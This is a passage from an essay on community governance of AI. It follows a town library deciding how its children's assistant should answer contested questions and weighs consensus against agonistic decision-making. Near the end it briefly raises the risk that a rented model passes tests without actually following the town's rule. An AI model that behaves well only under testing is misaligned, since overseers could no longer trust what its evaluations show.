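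Some harms aren't confined to one place. Tang describes how Taiwan dealt with fake investment advertisements that used the faces of well-known people. The government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to take part, and 447 citizens then deliberated online at 44 tables. More than 85 percent supported the resulting package, and the legislature passed amendments within months. Advertisers on social media now have to verify their real names. A town that made its own rule would have protected hardly anybody, because the same advertisements could reach people everywhere. Tang's best example of bottom-up AI governance therefore ended in a binding national rule.

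### One answer with a date for review

The remaining option is to adopt one binding default and let the losing side challenge it later. The town would publish the rule with its reasons, let the dissenters write their own statement, hear appeals of the kind contestable AI provides, and set a date for the rule to expire or be put to a new vote. Mushkani counts a missing "revision trigger" among the signs that a system has wrongly closed a dispute. A trigger is an event that forces a review before that date. For the library, it might be a dozen complaints about the same phrase, or the company replacing the underlying model.

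Of these methods, only this one can handle a decision that can't be divided. Such decisions will become more common as AI systems act as well as talk. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) proposes that systems acting for people with different perspectives should have explicit ways of ending an argument, such as a vote, an arbitrator or a referral to a human. If the library's assistant also ordered books for the children's room, it could describe every opinion about a book, but it would still have to either order the book or not.

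The losers bear most of the burden, since they have to live under the rule until the review. Reviews take up evenings, and a group with more free time can wear the others down. An expiry date can also backfire. If the library's instructions simply lapsed, the developer's default would apply again, and residents who preferred that default could bring it back by not attending the review. The town should therefore decide in advance what happens if nobody renews the rule. A later review also cannot undo permanent harm.

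### What the library should do

The right treatment for each of the library's disputes depends on whether the town needs one rule, whether it can undo a mistake, and who a mistake would hurt.

| Dispute | Is one rule needed? | Can the town undo a mistake? | Who bears the harm? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fully to explain where babies come from | Only at shared terminals | Mostly, since an adult can add to the answer or correct it | Children and parents, usually mildly | Short answer at terminals, family's choice on a child's card |
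| Whether a grandfather is in heaven | Only at shared terminals | For the next child, but not for this one | A grieving child, and families whose faith the reply misrepresents | Sympathy, no verdict, and someone to ask; family's choice on the card |
| Whether it is a sin to like other boys | Yes, a minimum for every child | Perhaps never | The boy, who has no vote | A minimum that no setting can override, and a vote on the rest |
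| Whether to have an assistant in the children's room | Yes | Yes, by switching it off | Children with nobody else to ask, or those who would otherwise have talked to a librarian | A one-year trial, after which the assistant goes unless residents renew it |

The short answer is the best default for the first question because it beat both others in the residents' rankings and parents who dislike it can choose something else. The reply about heaven needs more careful wording. The assistant might say that it is sorry her grandfather died, that her family can talk about this question with her, and that the librarian is at the desk if she would like company. This is closer to a referral than the secular parents wanted, but a full answer would have to say something about heaven, and no family could take that back afterward.

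At a minimum, the assistant would never tell the twelve-year-old that he is sinful, never offer his parents as the only people he can talk to, and never pass his question on to them. It would also name an adult outside the family, such as a school counselor. No parental setting could change any of this, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. He may lose his home if the town is wrong to refer him to his parents, but if it is wrong to withhold that referral, they can still teach him what they believe.

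This reasoning isn't neutral. A father who believes that his son's soul is at stake will say that the town has overlooked the worst and most permanent harm. The town can reply that a public library has to base its policy on dangers that people of any faith can recognize, but he has no reason to find that conclusive. He has lost, and the town should say so plainly in the published policy and include his objection. Residents could still vote on whether the assistant should go further, for example by telling the boy that there is nothing wrong with liking other boys, and they could vote again a year later.

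The library would also have to check the minimum against the company's rules for users under 18, and test whether the rented model keeps to it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models can produce similarly accurate outputs while differing widely in how well they follow an organization's own way of making decisions. So an assistant could give good replies in the tests without having learned why the boy's case was different.

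### How the two processes would differ

A consensus process and an agonistic process would probably give the nine-year-old the same answer. Consensus has an advantage on the question of heaven, because two families can rewrite a sentence until neither minds it. Organized sides campaigning over the sentence might never find that version, and the losers would have to live for a year with a phrase they resented.

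On the boy's question, a search for agreement might well end with a rule such as "respond kindly and suggest an adult he trusts". The congregation would take the adult to be a parent and the librarians a counselor, so both could sign. The model would then choose between the two readings. OpenAI says its own Model Spec should sharpen disagreements, "not hide them behind agreeable language". The residents could guard against this ambiguity by approving actual replies as well as principles, but then they might find they had no agreement. Unless they had agreed beforehand to fall back on a vote, the developer's default would remain in place.

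In an agonistic process, each side would write the reply it wanted and the town would vote. This would produce a clear rule and an identifiable losing side, which could immediately start organizing for the next vote. But the boy would also have heard the town argue in public for weeks about whether boys like him are sinners. An agonist might also want the screen to show that the town is divided. A note that families see things differently could be honest and harmless under an answer about heaven, but under the reply to this boy, he would learn from it that some of his neighbors think he is doing wrong. The dissent belongs in the published policy, where adults can use it to have the rule reconsidered.

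The two processes would also differ a year later. Under Cohen's view, the father could reopen the question if he had a new argument. Without one, the others could reasonably ask him to accept the result, since they have already answered him. An agonist would let him try again with the same argument, because he may have found more support or because the rule is still hurting his family. A fixed review date favors the agonist, since the review happens whether or not anyone has a new argument. It would also let the librarians report what had happened to the children who asked, none of whom could vote the first time.
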